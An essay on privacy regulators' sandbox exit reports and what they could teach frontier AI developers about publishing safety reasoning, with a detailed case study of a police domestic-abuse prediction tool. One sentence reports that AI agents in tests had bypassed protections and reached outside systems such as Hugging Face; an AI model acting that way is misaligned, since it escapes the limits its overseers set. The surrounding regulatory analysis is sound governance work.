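# Exit reports from privacy regulators' sandboxes as a model for publishing AI safety reasoning

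## Data protection sandboxes and AI safety cases: the background

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a regulator advises an organisation on a new product while the organisation is developing or testing it. Several data protection regulators, which enforce privacy law, run sandboxes. When a project ends, they publish an exit report summarising the questions the regulator and the organisation examined, the regulator's advice and the outcome. Many of the products use machine learning, so the exit reports amount to a public record of how developers and regulators have reasoned about the risks of particular AI systems.

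The companies that build the most capable AI models face a similar decision, with more at stake, when they judge whether a system is safe enough to release. They publish a lot about their tests but less about how they use the results to decide. Exit reports are one possible model for publishing that reasoning.

### What a data protection regulator does

Britain's data protection regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Norway's is Datatilsynet and France's is the CNIL. All three enforce a form of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018. Norway follows it as a member of the European Economic Area, and Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the Union.

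The law covers personal data, meaning any information about a person whom someone could identify, which is a broader category than many developers expect. According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021), some participants in its first sandbox thought that encrypting their data had made it anonymous. Encrypted data is still personal data when an organisation keeps the key, because the organisation can still identify the people in it.

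These authorities both enforce the law and advise developers. Paul and Åm (2025), in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, studied the Norwegian sandbox by reading its documents and interviewing three officials. They describe Datatilsynet as primarily a supervisory authority that can inspect, fine and ban. In the early summer of 2020, it banned the country's contact-tracing app after first trying to resolve matters through dialogue with the health authorities behind it. In a sandbox, it works with a developer as a partner, which its officials called "a new way of working".

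### The principles that recur in exit reports

The same few principles recur in exit reports. The ten organisations that entered the ICO's first sandbox in 2019 give a fair idea of what each principle requires.

An organisation first needs a *legal basis*, a ground in law that permits it to use personal data for a given purpose. The GDPR lists six, including the person's consent, a task in the public interest and the organisation's legitimate interests. It sets extra conditions for sensitive data such as health records and biometrics. Heathrow Airport wanted to use facial recognition at check-in, bag drop and boarding. Because the airport planned to make this optional, consent was the obvious basis, but consent is valid only if passengers can refuse without being disadvantaged.

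*Purpose limitation* means that an organisation may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. The Greater London Authority wanted to analyse health, social and crime data together to reduce violence, but people give doctors their information to get medical care. Machine learning adds a complication because building a model and using it on people are different activities. Jisc, a not-for-profit body that serves British universities and colleges, was working on a code of practice for using records of student activity to improve support services. The ICO concluded from that project that research and live operation are separate uses of data, and that an organisation should assess the risks and legal requirements of each on its own.

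*Data minimisation* is the rule that an organisation should use no more personal data than its purpose requires. This rule is hard to apply to machine learning because developers often cannot tell which data will be useful until they have tried it. Some participants in the ICO's sandbox wanted to include data sets before exploring how they related to the rest. The ICO told them to use unidentifiable information where they could and to have an evidence-based reason for including any personal data. It also suggested starting with a trial limited by area, number of people, fields collected or length of time.

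*Fairness* covers uses of data that people would not expect or that harm them without justification. In machine learning, much of the discussion concerns bias, where a model works worse for some groups than for others. Onfido, which verifies people's identities remotely from biometric data, joined the sandbox to research how to find and reduce bias in its models.

*Accuracy* has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In data protection law, it means that personal data must be correct and, where necessary, up to date. In machine learning, it means how often a model's output is right. A single accuracy percentage doesn't distinguish between false negatives, which are real cases the model misses, and false positives, which are harmless cases it flags. FutureFlow, a start-up whose platform traces flows of money to find financial crime, hoped to detect more crime with fewer false positives, each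 of which puts an innocent customer under suspicion.

*Transparency* requires an organisation to tell people what it does with their data, usually in a privacy notice. The drug company Novartis drafted one during its sandbox project so that the National Health Service, which was going to use the product, could adapt it.

In a *data protection impact assessment*, an organisation lists the risks that its use of data poses to people and explains how it will reduce them. The GDPR requires one whenever the use is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, as new technologies often do. The ICO found that participants tended to confuse risks to the people the data is about with risks to the organisation, and its staff helped them through successive drafts. The impact assessment is the nearest thing in privacy law to the safety arguments that AI companies write. The GDPR does not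 require organisations to publish it, so an exit report may be the only public information about what went into it.

### From financial regulation to privacy

The sandbox began in finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, set out the idea in *Regulatory sandbox*, a November 2015 report to the Treasury. The report describes a "safe space" in which businesses could try out new products without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. The FCA could grant a new firm a restricted licence for the length of the test, waive some of its own rules, or issue a letter promising to take no enforcement action over the test. To protect customers, the FCA considered letting firms test only on people who had given informed consent, as in clinical trials.

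The FCA opened applications to its regulatory sandbox in June 2016. It received 146 applications over the first two rounds and accepted 50, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). From the start, every firm had to submit a final report on its test before leaving, but these reports went to the regulator and were not yet used to inform outsiders. The public got the FCA's own overview of the year, which describes, for example, an unnamed firm that used a digital currency to transfer money from sterling into South African rand.

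Other regulators picked up the idea, in sectors that Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, lists as transport, energy, telecommunications and health. In privacy, Singapore moved early: its data protection commission explained in 2017 how a proposed sandbox would work, as the CIPL's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Data Protection* (2019) recounts. (CIPL, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, is a privacy think tank.)

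The ICO asked for views on a sandbox in autumn 2018 and opened a trial "beta phase" to applications in March 2019. By September, 65 organisations had applied and the ICO had chosen ten. Each had to show that its product used personal data in an innovative way, offered a demonstrable public benefit and fell in a "grey area" of the law. The exit reports therefore cover cases that the ICO chose partly because the legal answer was not obvious. The ICO planned for projects of up to twelve months, but the pandemic caused delays, and nine of the ten participants finished between June 2020 and March 2021. The first two exit reports covered Heathrow and Jisc (Research Live, *ICO releases first two regulatory sandbox reports*).

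Norway's sandbox was about AI from the start. Datatilsynet, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, had lobbied for one for some years, partly inspired by a visit to its British counterpart, and the government included the idea in its national AI strategy of 2020. The sandbox was set up that year, and the first projects began in 2021. There were 25 applicants for four places in the first round and 21 for four in the second. Paul and Åm count 16 projects by December 2024, most of them three to six months long. One project examined whether a Norwegian university could lawfully use Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, and the university decided afterwards against a full roll-out. Publication of the reasoning is a condition of taking part. Datatilsynet's website describes the arrangement as free guidance in exchange for "full openness about the assessments that are made".

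Unlike the FCA's sandbox, the British and Norwegian privacy sandboxes give participants no exemption from the rules, as Paul and Åm point out. The ICO's *Sandbox terms and conditions* offer some leniency for accidental breaches, but participants must still comply with the law in full. Developers mainly gain advice. The ICO would like to go further, and in July 2026 it concluded that a second kind of sandbox, with time-limited exemptions from selected data protection rules, was feasible. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says*, reported that this would require an act of Parliament and that the ICO expected only about 36 organisations to use it through 2040.

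Exit reports on AI will soon become more common because the EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up or join at least one AI sandbox. A European Commission regulation of 10 November 2026 gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for these sandboxes and sets rules for the content of their exit reports, according to the recitals reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026).

### The terms of frontier AI safety

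A *frontier developer* is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and people with bad intentions could use the same abilities.

To find out how far that danger goes, developers run *capability evaluations*, tests of whether a model can do something dangerous. For cyberattacks, the testers might build a simulated company network, tell the model to break into it and record how far it gets. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may not have given it good enough tools, enough attempts or the right instructions. A low score is therefore harder to interpret than a high one, but a company needs a low score to argue that a model is harmless.

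A *safety framework* is a developer's published set of rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches given levels of capability. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A framework might, for example, require the company to add stronger safeguards before releasing a model that can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. When the developer releases a model, it publishes a *system card* that describes the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards it put in place.

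A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain began to require operators of offshore installations to submit safety cases to a regulator after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. For an AI model, the claim might be that a chatbot, offered only through the company's own website, gives criminals no serious help in breaking into computer networks. The developer could argue that the model did badly in hacking tests and that a filter blocks most dangerous requests. A critic can then question whether the tests were hard enough to show what the model can do, and whether anyone skilled has tried to get around the filter. A system card can report many results without setting out an argument that critics can challenge step by step.

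### What outsiders can see

The company that builds a model usually decides whether to release it. Outsiders see the conclusion and part of the evidence. In an invented example, a company reports in a system card that its model completed three of ten hacking tasks, and that this puts it below the level at which the safety framework requires stronger safeguards. A reader may believe both statements and still not know why three out of ten is low enough, how many attempts the testers allowed, or what score would have changed the decision. Companies have some good reasons for withholding material, since a full account of a dangerous test could help an attacker. But that risk doesn't seem to justify withholding the reasons for choosing the threshold.

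Regulators have begun to ask their own questions, usually after something has gone wrong. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the ICO had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute about tests and deployments of AI agents, which are models that act on a computer by themselves. In some of the reported cases, agents had bypassed protections, and in some they had reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

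The ICO, a privacy regulator, already supervises frontier developers. It set up a programme to do this in 2025, and ten companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have since changed how they handle personal data or committed to do so. The ICO's authority comes from data protection law, so it can press a company on whether a model contains personal data, but its remit mostly excludes whether the model is too good at breaking into networks to be released.

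Exit reports on the smaller systems that go through a sandbox make public some of what the invented system card leaves out: which questions seemed difficult, what the regulator advised, and why. Could similar reports show the public how a frontier developer uses its test results to decide on a release?

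## What an exit report is, who writes it and what legal weight it has

In its letter to new sandbox participants, the ICO promises an exit report that will summarise their involvement, "including any challenges encountered and outcomes".

The ICO publishes these reports mainly for other developers, not for members of the public who want to check its reasoning. Its *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2026) on the Cancer Awareness Trust says the purpose is to "share key learnings with innovators facing similar questions". The Trust had planned a free website that would use generative AI to answer questions about cancer.

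An exit report is based on advice that sandbox staff give on a single product, working from what the participant tells them. An auditor, by contrast, tests whether an organisation complies with the rules. Clause 1.6 of the ICO's terms warns that its feedback is not "a full examination or audit" and will not identify every risk. The ICO's *During the Sandbox* says the team also does not go looking for problems elsewhere in the organisation. If an exit report doesn't mention a risk, a reader can't conclude that the ICO looked for it and found nothing.

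An exit report contains advice, which the participant may decline to follow. It is not an approval. Under clause 8.3, participants may not state or imply that the ICO has endorsed their product or accepted that it complies with the law, and the ICO forbids them to market it as "ICO-approved". The report is also not an enforcement decision, in which a regulator finds that an organisation has broken the law and can fine it or order it to change.

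In the British sandbox, the regulator writes the exit report and has the final say over it, whereas a company chooses the contents of its own statements, such as system cards.

### From the plan to the published report

A project begins with the letter of acceptance. The ICO and the participant then have up to a month to agree a sandbox plan, which may set the limits of any testing, the measures of success, the safeguards, the milestones and the end date. The product must not have launched, unless the organisation expects to expand it significantly. Until the project ends, the participant may use personal data for it only in pilots, internal development, tests and demonstrations. At regular review meetings, the participant must satisfy the ICO that it is on course to fulfil the plan. It must also write an exit plan, which the ICO approves in advance, for closing the project early with as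 little harm as possible to the people whose data it uses.

The sandbox plan shapes the exit report. The ICO and the Cancer Awareness Trust, for example, agreed four objectives: to map the flow of personal data, find a legal basis, develop an ethical framework supported by an impact assessment, and explore ways to anonymise the data. The exit report lists these objectives and then addresses the legal questions in much the same order, so readers can see what the two sides meant to examine. However, the public learns the objectives only at the end. When a project starts, the ICO asks for consent to publish only the participant's name and a short description of the product.

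According to the ICO's *What will happen when we exit the Sandbox?*, the ICO holds a final meeting at the end of a project and then sends the participant the report. Under the entry letter, the participant sees a draft and can comment before publication. Clause 8.5 of the terms commits the ICO only to asking for comments "where reasonably possible" and trying to take them into account. The ICO keeps the right, "acting entirely in our own discretion", to publish the report and decide its contents and timing.

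This right applies however the project ends. Either side can leave at two weeks' notice, but a company can't prevent a report by leaving. The participant can therefore influence the report only through persuasion, though this may still have a large effect. The public sees neither the draft nor the comments, so readers can't tell whether a mildly worded criticism was harsher in the first version.

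The ICO has the right to publish exit reports, but its terms don't require it to. Its *2025* page lists five projects that ended that year and links to exit reports for four of them. In the fifth, Eclipse Digital Solutions and Geutebruck (UK) developed an AI system to predict and prevent falls among people in social care. They left the sandbox in November 2025, and the ICO doesn't explain on the page why the link is missing.

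The ICO can also decide how much detail a report includes. Shortly before it published the report on the Cancer Awareness Trust, it learned that the trust had gone into liquidation. It therefore published the general lessons "rather than a detailed account of organisational delivery".

Timing also varies. Meta, which was working on a more private way to measure the effect of online advertising, joined in July 2024 and left in September 2025. The ICO published the report on Meta's project the same month, according to the ICO's *Latest news*. The Cancer Awareness Trust joined in April 2024, and its report is dated March 2026. A frontier developer can release several models in that time, so a report produced on the same schedule would probably describe a system the company had already replaced.

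Participants have little opportunity to publish a competing account. Under clause 8.4, they need the ICO's written consent to tell outsiders that they are or were in the sandbox. Clause 1.10 bars them from passing on the ICO's feedback without permission, except to staff, advisers and contractors who need it and keep it confidential. These rules make it harder for a company to quote a favourable sentence out of context in its advertising. They also mean that outsiders usually have only the ICO's summary of its advice and cannot compare it with the advice itself.

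### What a participant can keep back

Under clause 7.1 of the ICO's terms, a participant that wants to protect information must identify in writing what it considers confidential and give "clear reasons". The ICO then undertakes not to disclose it without written consent, subject to several exceptions. The ICO may use the information to write public guidance, without naming the source. It may also pass the information to other regulators and public bodies, in Britain or abroad, to check claims in the company's application or to carry out its own functions.

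It is less clear how this promise fits with the ICO's control over the exit report. Clause 8.5 lets the ICO determine the report's contents, and clause 7.2 protects confidential information unless another clause permits disclosure. A lawyer could argue that clause 8.5 gives that permission. But the ICO's staff also have a duty of confidentiality under section 132 of the Data Protection Act 2018, so the clause probably does not allow them to publish trade secrets. The more natural reading is that the ICO decides how to describe the project, but the company can still keep particular facts confidential if it has good reasons.

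Outsiders can also use freedom of information law. The ICO is a public authority, so anyone can ask it for documents a participant has supplied. Under clause 7.6, the ICO will try to tell the participant about a request and to apply the relevant exemptions, but the ICO makes the final decision. The exemptions it lists for sandbox material cover information given in confidence, commercial interests and the conduct of public affairs, so a requester could get very little. But the ICO would still have to consider the request and apply a legal test, whereas a private company can ignore a question about what it left out of a system card.

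The terms do not require the ICO to mark omissions in an exit report. If a company persuades the ICO to leave out a test result, the reader may never learn that the result exists. The report also does not have to include the reasons the company gave under clause 7.1.

### How much weight the advice carries

The ICO's advice doesn't bind the participant, the courts, other data protection authorities or the ICO itself. Under clause 1.11 of the terms, the ICO may later take a different position, for instance because it has received new information or the law has changed. The advice covers only UK data protection law, and the ICO accepts no liability for the opinions it gives. Customers and other third parties keep whatever rights they had.

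The advice still has some practical force. A participant that rejects it may be breaking the law, and the ICO would then have to consider using its powers. If the participant follows it, the ICO promises to "have regard to" the views it expressed in the sandbox when it considers any later action. This promise gives the ICO a reason to be consistent but doesn't guarantee that it will be.

Participants also get a conditional assurance about enforcement, which the ICO calls "comfort". It covers accidental breaches of data protection law while a participant is developing or testing the product in the sandbox. The ICO will first talk to the participant to establish the facts. It considers enforcement unlikely to be appropriate if the participant meets five conditions:

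- it tried to identify the risks and reduce them;
- it reports any actual or potential breach immediately;
- it has acted on the ICO's advice;
- it stops the data use in question;
- it deals with the ICO's concerns promptly and satisfactorily.

Suppose a start-up is testing a model on patient records and discovers that it has sent a contractor a file that still contains the patients' names. It stops the test, tells the ICO the same day and corrects its procedure. If it had also planned for such risks and taken the ICO's advice, it could expect to avoid a penalty. If it had ignored advice to remove the names, it would lose much of this protection, even though clause 1.10 allowed it to reject the advice. In either case, it would still have the ordinary legal duty to report serious breaches within 72 hours.

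The assurance ends with the project. If the ICO investigates the product later, it will consider the company's participation, which may help or hurt the company. Enforcement becomes more likely if the company withheld information that would have made a material difference to the ICO's assessment. The ICO can also expel a participant at once for knowingly withholding something it should have disclosed. These rules give companies a reason to be frank with the regulator, but not necessarily with the public, since a company can disclose a weakness to the ICO and ask it to keep the details confidential.

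An exit report may come with a "statement of regulatory comfort" if the ICO considers one appropriate and both sides agree. Even with such a statement, the report is not an approval, because the ban on claiming endorsement still applies.

### Changes in Britain during 2026

On 30 September 2026, a new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). A single commissioner used to hold all the legal powers, but a board now shares responsibility for decisions. The regulator's role and powers are the same, and the sandbox terms and existing exit reports still carry the ICO's name.

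Changes to the sandbox are at an earlier stage. In January, the ICO (2026) announced that it had received funding from the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government body, to find improvements to the existing sandbox and to study the proposed second kind, which would offer temporary exemptions. MLex's *Sandbox to test AI uses is only feasible with new legislation* (2026) reports that the second kind would need a new law and safeguards for the ICO's independence and people's rights. In August, *UK privacy regulator eyes bigger AI role with statutory code, sandbox* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the government intended to legislate.

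The ICO can improve its current sandbox without waiting for Parliament. In a statement quoted in UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox* (2026), it promised to make the sandbox faster, "with clearer outputs and conclusions for those who participate". Clearer conclusions could make exit reports more useful to outsiders, who often want to know whether the regulator was satisfied. But the ICO made this promise to participants, and it could keep it by giving them firmer advice in private.

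### Norway, France and Denmark

Norway's privacy regulator, Datatilsynet, publishes a plan at the start of each project as well as a final report, so outsiders can compare the questions the regulator and the participant set out to answer with the ones they answered. Participants must agree to openness to enter the sandbox. As in Britain, the regulator's advice is not binding.

In recent Norwegian finance projects, however, the participants wrote the reports themselves. A company knows its own product best and may describe it more precisely than a regulator could. But it also has a stake in how the project looks, and readers no longer get an independent account of which arguments the regulator found weak. These reports are closer to a company's own statement than the British ones are, though both come from the same kind of supervised project.

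France's CNIL has put its recommendations for several projects into one document. A lawyer who wants the regulator's view of a recurring problem may find this more convenient than separate reports. It is less helpful to someone who wants to follow one developer's reasoning from the first difficulty to the final design, because the general advice leaves less space for the details of each case.

Denmark's data protection authority and Agency for Digital Government run a sandbox together and publish joint reports. Joint authorship suits AI products that raise questions under more than one law. According to UKTN, the ICO acknowledged in July 2026 that sandboxes such as its own struggle with issues where several regulators must balance risks against each other. This problem is unusually severe for frontier AI because one model may raise concerns about privacy, computer security and biological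 weapons.

### The EU's AI Act

Exit reports under the AI Act will carry more legal weight than the British ones but are less likely to be published. The national sandboxes were originally due by 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act as part of a package to simplify the rules, and the amended wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* gives member states an extra year.

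Under Article 57(7), the national authority must give each participant an exit report on the activities in the sandbox, their results and what the two sides learned. On request, it must also give written proof of the activities the participant completed successfully. The participant can use both documents to help show that its product complies with the Act. The authorities that police products on the market, and the bodies that assess some high-risk products before sale, must take the documents "positively into account" and speed up their checks to a reasonable extent.

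Article 57(8) allows publication only if the company and the authority both explicitly agree. Even the European Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member state representatives, need the company's agreement to see the report. In Britain, the ICO can publish even if a participant objects.

The veto is likely to distort what the public sees. A company has good reason to release a favourable report, which may impress customers and investors, but it can withhold one that describes an unsolved problem. An authority embarrassed by its own advice can also keep a report private. If many do so, the published reports will make the sandbox projects look more successful than they were.

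A reasonable argument for the veto is that companies may tell a regulator more when they control what becomes public, and a sandbox is of little use if participants hide their difficulties. Experience in Britain and Norway suggests that publication deters companies less than this argument implies. Both regulators had several times as many applicants as places in their first rounds, even though exit reports were part of the arrangement. Those figures leave out any companies that didn't apply because they disliked the publicity.

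The Act also gives participants firmer protection from penalties than the ICO does, and requires less openness from them. If a company that is preparing a product for the market keeps to its sandbox plan and terms, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for infringing the Act. This protection can extend to other laws, including data protection law, if the regulators responsible for those laws took an active part in supervising the system and gave guidance. The company remains liable for damage to third parties, and the authority can suspend tests if there is no effective way to reduce a serious risk.

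The detailed rules for these sandboxes are in the Commission's regulation of November 2026, which followed a December 2025 draft. Article 58 required the Commission to set common principles for several stages of a project, including the exit report (European Commission, *Article 58*). In the recitals, which Europalov reproduces, the Commission describes exit reports as useful for spreading lessons and encourages authorities, participants and outsiders to discuss the results with one another. An authority that publishes a report should use an official EU language, if possible one that many foreign developers understand. The Commission also stresses that leaving a sandbox is not an approval and creates no presumption that a product complies with the Act.

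The veto still applies, because an implementing regulation cannot override the Act. The public will still get some information, because national authorities must report each year on their sandboxes and put these reports, or extracts from them, online. The reports must cover incidents, good practice and lessons learned, and may resemble the FCA's overview of its sandbox's first year more than a set of exit reports. Data protection regulators can keep their own sandboxes and publication rules, since Article 57 does not affect sandboxes set up under other laws.

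Under one of the amendments, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, may now set up its own sandbox. It would be open to certain AI systems that the Office supervises, including products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Smaller companies would have priority, but a frontier developer could apply with a new chatbot or agent. The Office would then have to write an exit report on the product, and the developer could refuse to let the report be published.

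## How one report reasons: a police tool that predicts domestic abuse

In October 2025, the ICO published a 20-page exit report on the Domestic Abuse Assessment Tool, a machine learning model that West Yorkshire Police want to use when they respond to domestic abuse. The report is among the fullest recent accounts of a regulator and a developer discussing how a predictive model could go wrong. The force serves about 2.2 million people in and around Leeds and Bradford. According to the ICO, the force believed when it entered the sandbox that the tool could reduce domestic murders. It also hoped that taking part would help it be open with people who were worried about the work.

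The project ran from March 2024 to July 2025. Policing has its own data protection rules, in Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018. They resemble the UK GDPR on fairness and data minimisation but have no explicit principle of transparency, because telling people how the police use their data could sometimes damage an investigation.

### What the tool predicts

Most British police forces assess the risk to a domestic abuse victim with a checklist called DASH. Officers ask the victim a set of questions and use the answers to help decide which cases to refer to a conference where local agencies share information about people at high risk. Turner, Medina and Brown, whose study the ICO cites, found that each question was at best a weak predictor of further abuse and that officers' predictions were little better than random. A statistical model using the same answers did only modestly better,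 which suggests that the poor predictions are partly due to the questions.

The new tool relies on police records. A member of staff enters details about the victim and the suspect, and the application retrieves numerical data about both from the force's crime records. The model then predicts one of three outcomes over the next 12 months:

- no further domestic abuse incident;
- a "less serious" incident, such as criminal damage under £5,000;
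- a "more serious" incident, such as sexual assault, kidnapping or arson that endangers life.

The force's own policies set the line between less serious and more serious cases. The model learns only from incidents that reached the police, so a victim who has stopped calling the police looks the same in the data as one who is now safe.

The force developed the model with the Cambridge Centre for Evidence Based Policing, supplying records of 786,632 domestic abuse incidents from 2010 to 2022, along with other crimes and incidents linked to the same victims and suspects. The centre trained the model on about 250,000 incidents, using more than 140 predictor variables, and tested it on another 250,000. Testing on separate cases shows whether the patterns hold beyond the training data, but the ICO doesn't publish the test results.

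The police have stressed that the tool will support decisions, not make them. Officers are meant to weigh the prediction alongside the checklist and their own experience. They might then visit the scene, seek a protective order or tell someone about a partner's violent past.

### Why leaving out race is not enough

The force gave the Cambridge centre no data on race, age or other characteristics that the Equality Act 2010 protects. The ICO agreed that this probably respected the data minimisation principle, since the centre didn't need the data to build the model. But a model can treat groups differently without it. If people from one ethnic group live mostly in a few postcodes, and the police have recorded more crime there, a model that uses postcodes can reproduce that pattern. The ICO calls a variable like postcode a "proxy variable". The force had already removed postcodes, and the ICO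 advised it to set up a clear process, overseen by its ethics panel, for finding other proxies.

Late in the project, the ICO suggested a statistical method:

1. Find variables that correlate highly with a protected characteristic, "for example, between 70 to 100 per cent".
2. Check whether each of these variables explains some of the difference in outcomes between groups.
3. Check whether removing it would affect the tool's accuracy.
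4. Record the proxies in an index of data that the force should not use in decisions about individuals.

The ICO doesn't explain what the force should do if removing a proxy makes the tool much worse at finding victims in danger. Read literally, the fourth step excludes every proxy, which would make the accuracy check pointless.

Testing variables one at a time can also miss proxies that work in combination. Suppose four variables are uncorrelated with one another, and each has a correlation of 0.4 with membership of an ethnic group. A test with a threshold of 0.7 would flag none of them. But a linear model could combine them into a score whose correlation with membership is √(4 × 0.4²) = 0.8, which is above the threshold. The first version of the police tool used more than 140 variables, so the number of possible combinations was enormous. Lowering the threshold would catch more proxies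 but also flag many useful variables.

The ICO also recommended that the force monitor how bias differs between the tool and DASH, and write down in advance how it would investigate a discrepancy. This monitoring could reveal unequal treatment even when nobody has found the proxies that cause it.

The force also had to consider whether the model had enough data. The Cambridge centre had kept only the variables that contributed most to accuracy. The ICO warned that using too little data can also be unlawful if the police judge someone on incomplete information. One known gap was coercive control, a pattern of controlling behaviour historically under-reported in crime records. The force responded by applying the model to updated data and adjusting its threshold for high-harm cases. It planned to submit new variables to an ethics and governance board, which the ICO considered a useful way to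 decide whether the variables were necessary.

### Which errors matter most

A single accuracy figure would be a poor test of this tool because serious violence follows only some incidents. If 30 of 1,000 incidents led to a serious offence within a year, a model that always predicted no serious offence would be right 97 per cent of the time but miss all 30.

The force therefore planned to count false negatives, false positives and correct predictions separately for each demographic group it had data on. It wanted to give the most weight to the errors, and the ICO generally agreed. A false negative can leave a victim without protection. The force called false positives "wasteful", and the ICO added that they can also do harm, because unnecessary police intervention can restrict a person's freedom of movement and association.

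False positives can also harm people outside the case by taking officers away from other victims. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found an example in West Yorkshire, which it reported in *PEEL 2025–27*. In 2025, the force began Operation Rapid, which required officers to respond to domestic abuse incidents within an hour. This created a huge backlog of other incidents, including reports of sexual offences and child abuse, some of which waited for weeks. Operation Rapid was a rule about response times, not a predictive model, but a model that flagged too many cases could put the same pressure on officers.

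The ICO and the force discussed how to balance the two errors, but the ICO doesn't report a conclusion. The force still had to decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one more serious case, and how accurate the model had to be. It also wasn't clear how the terms applied to three outcomes. For example, if the model predicts criminal damage and the suspect commits a sexual assault, the model has correctly predicted another incident but missed the serious harm.

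The main test is whether the tool makes fewer errors than DASH. This may be a low bar, given what Turner and colleagues found. The comparison in West Yorkshire also favours the tool, because it uses outcomes that the developers chose for it. *Hampshire and Thames Valley Police*, a government transparency record on a similar model in two other forces, reports that DASH put 46.83 per cent of cases in the right risk category and that an early version of the new model did 20 percentage points better. But the developers had defined those categories for their own model, whereas DASH has no fixed period or precise outcome to predict. West Yorkshire's force can still learn from its comparison which method better predicts recorded harm over a year.

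According to the ICO, the test would show whether the tool identifies risk better than DASH "across most demographic groups". A tool could pass that test and still be worse than DASH for one group. But the ICO also told the force that it must look for the cause of any discriminatory outcomes it finds and act, either by changing how the model learns or by modifying it after training.

### Groups with little data

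A model is likely to be less accurate for a small minority because it has fewer examples to learn from. West Yorkshire Police had already found that some groups were under-represented in the data. The usual remedy is to collect more data. But in some of the report's firmest advice, the ICO considered this "highly unlikely to be appropriate" here, because the police would be gathering extra information about people who might already be vulnerable.

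A drawback of the advice is that, if the tool misses more serious cases in a minority group, the force will find it hard to detect the problem and victims in that group will bear the consequences. The force tests for statistically significant differences in error rates. Suppose the tool misses 20 per cent of serious cases overall but 6 out of 20 (30 per cent) in a small group. Even if the true rate were 20 per cent for everyone, chance alone would produce six or more misses in 20 cases about one time in five. The difference would therefore not be significant, but the force couldn't conclude from this that the tool was fair.

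The ICO recognised part of this difficulty, warning that relying on statistics alone could be misguided where data was incomplete. It told the force to examine its governance and its compliance with discrimination law as well, and recommended that officers use their own judgement to counter discriminatory results. The tool's fairness therefore depends partly on the officers whose predictions it is supposed to improve.

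### How officers use the score

The ICO advised that officers should see the tool's score only after making their own risk assessment. An officer who sees a "more serious" prediction first may look for reasons to agree with it. This tendency to rely too much on a computer's output is called automation bias. If the officer's view is already on record, a supervisor can see whether the score changed it. The ICO suggested using access logs and quality checks to make sure that officers made their own assessment first.

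This safeguard works only if officers and supervisors record their reasons properly. *Recommendations* (2026), from the police complaints watchdog, the IOPC, describes an investigation in which West Yorkshire supervisors had failed to consider all the available information when reviewing DASH assessments. Their notes also lacked the detail to show how they had reached their decisions. The force accepted the watchdog's recommendation to improve its record keeping and has updated its template for supervisors.

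The ICO and the force also discussed whether to show officers how much weight the model gives each factor. For instance, an officer who knows that a high score comes mainly from old offences may have reason to think they matter less in a particular case. The force decided to consider covering the weightings in training, so that officers would have a general idea of them without facing too much technical detail during an incident. The ICO said the training should also explain the limits of machine learning, and that officers should know the tool's error rates.

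The ICO asked the force to record every disagreement between an officer and the tool. These records could show whether the tool is fair by itself or whether officers are correcting its bias. The ICO also suggested using how often officers want to overturn predictions as one measure of accuracy, but warned that officers may overturn correct ones. If an officer lowers a prediction of serious violence and the suspect then attacks the victim, a measure that treats every overruling as the tool's mistake would count a correct prediction as wrong.

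Checking predictions against later events can mislead, because if officers act on a high-risk prediction and prevent an attack, the force's data will show a false positive. The developers of the Hampshire and Thames Valley Police model list this among their risks and say they do not know whether earlier police action changed outcomes. The ICO doesn't discuss the problem in the West Yorkshire report, although the plans for the trial made it more pressing. The West Yorkshire force first planned a shadow pilot, in which a tool normally runs in the background without directing the response. It then changed to a trial deployment, in which officers use the predictions and may alter the outcomes that the force later measures.

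### When an extra review becomes a legal question

Under section 49 of the Data Protection Act, the police may not make a "significant decision" about someone solely by automated means unless the law requires or authorises it. An officer would decide how to respond to each incident, so the tool seemed to fall outside this rule. But under the early plans, if the model rated a case high risk and DASH gave it a lower rating, a supervisor would review it again. The force asked the ICO whether giving a case this extra review could itself be a significant decision.

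The ICO told the force to consider whether a person was meaningfully involved in choosing which cases received the review. If the mismatch triggered the review automatically, the supervisor would become involved only after that choice. The force also had to work out whether the review affected the outcome, for example by giving a case another chance to have its first risk assessment overturned. The police explained that every incident already goes through several human checks. The ICO thought the extra review might therefore make little difference, in which case section 49 would not apply.

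The report left the conclusion to the force and recommended drawing a decision tree of the whole response to see where the tool changed anything. This puts the force in an awkward position, because the review is legally safer the less it changes, but it doesn't protect victims if it changes nothing. The force's strongest answer would be to show that a person makes a real choice at every point that matters.

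The ICO based its advice on the law as it stood before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions. It expected the new provisions to take effect in 2026, so another force would need to check the current law before relying on this part of the report.

### Where the score goes and what the public learns

If the force stored the risk score in a general police system, officers might see a high-risk flag beside a person's name during an investigation unrelated to domestic abuse, and the flag could influence their decisions. The ICO warned that this could breach purpose limitation. The force had not finalised where to record the score when it began working with the ICO.

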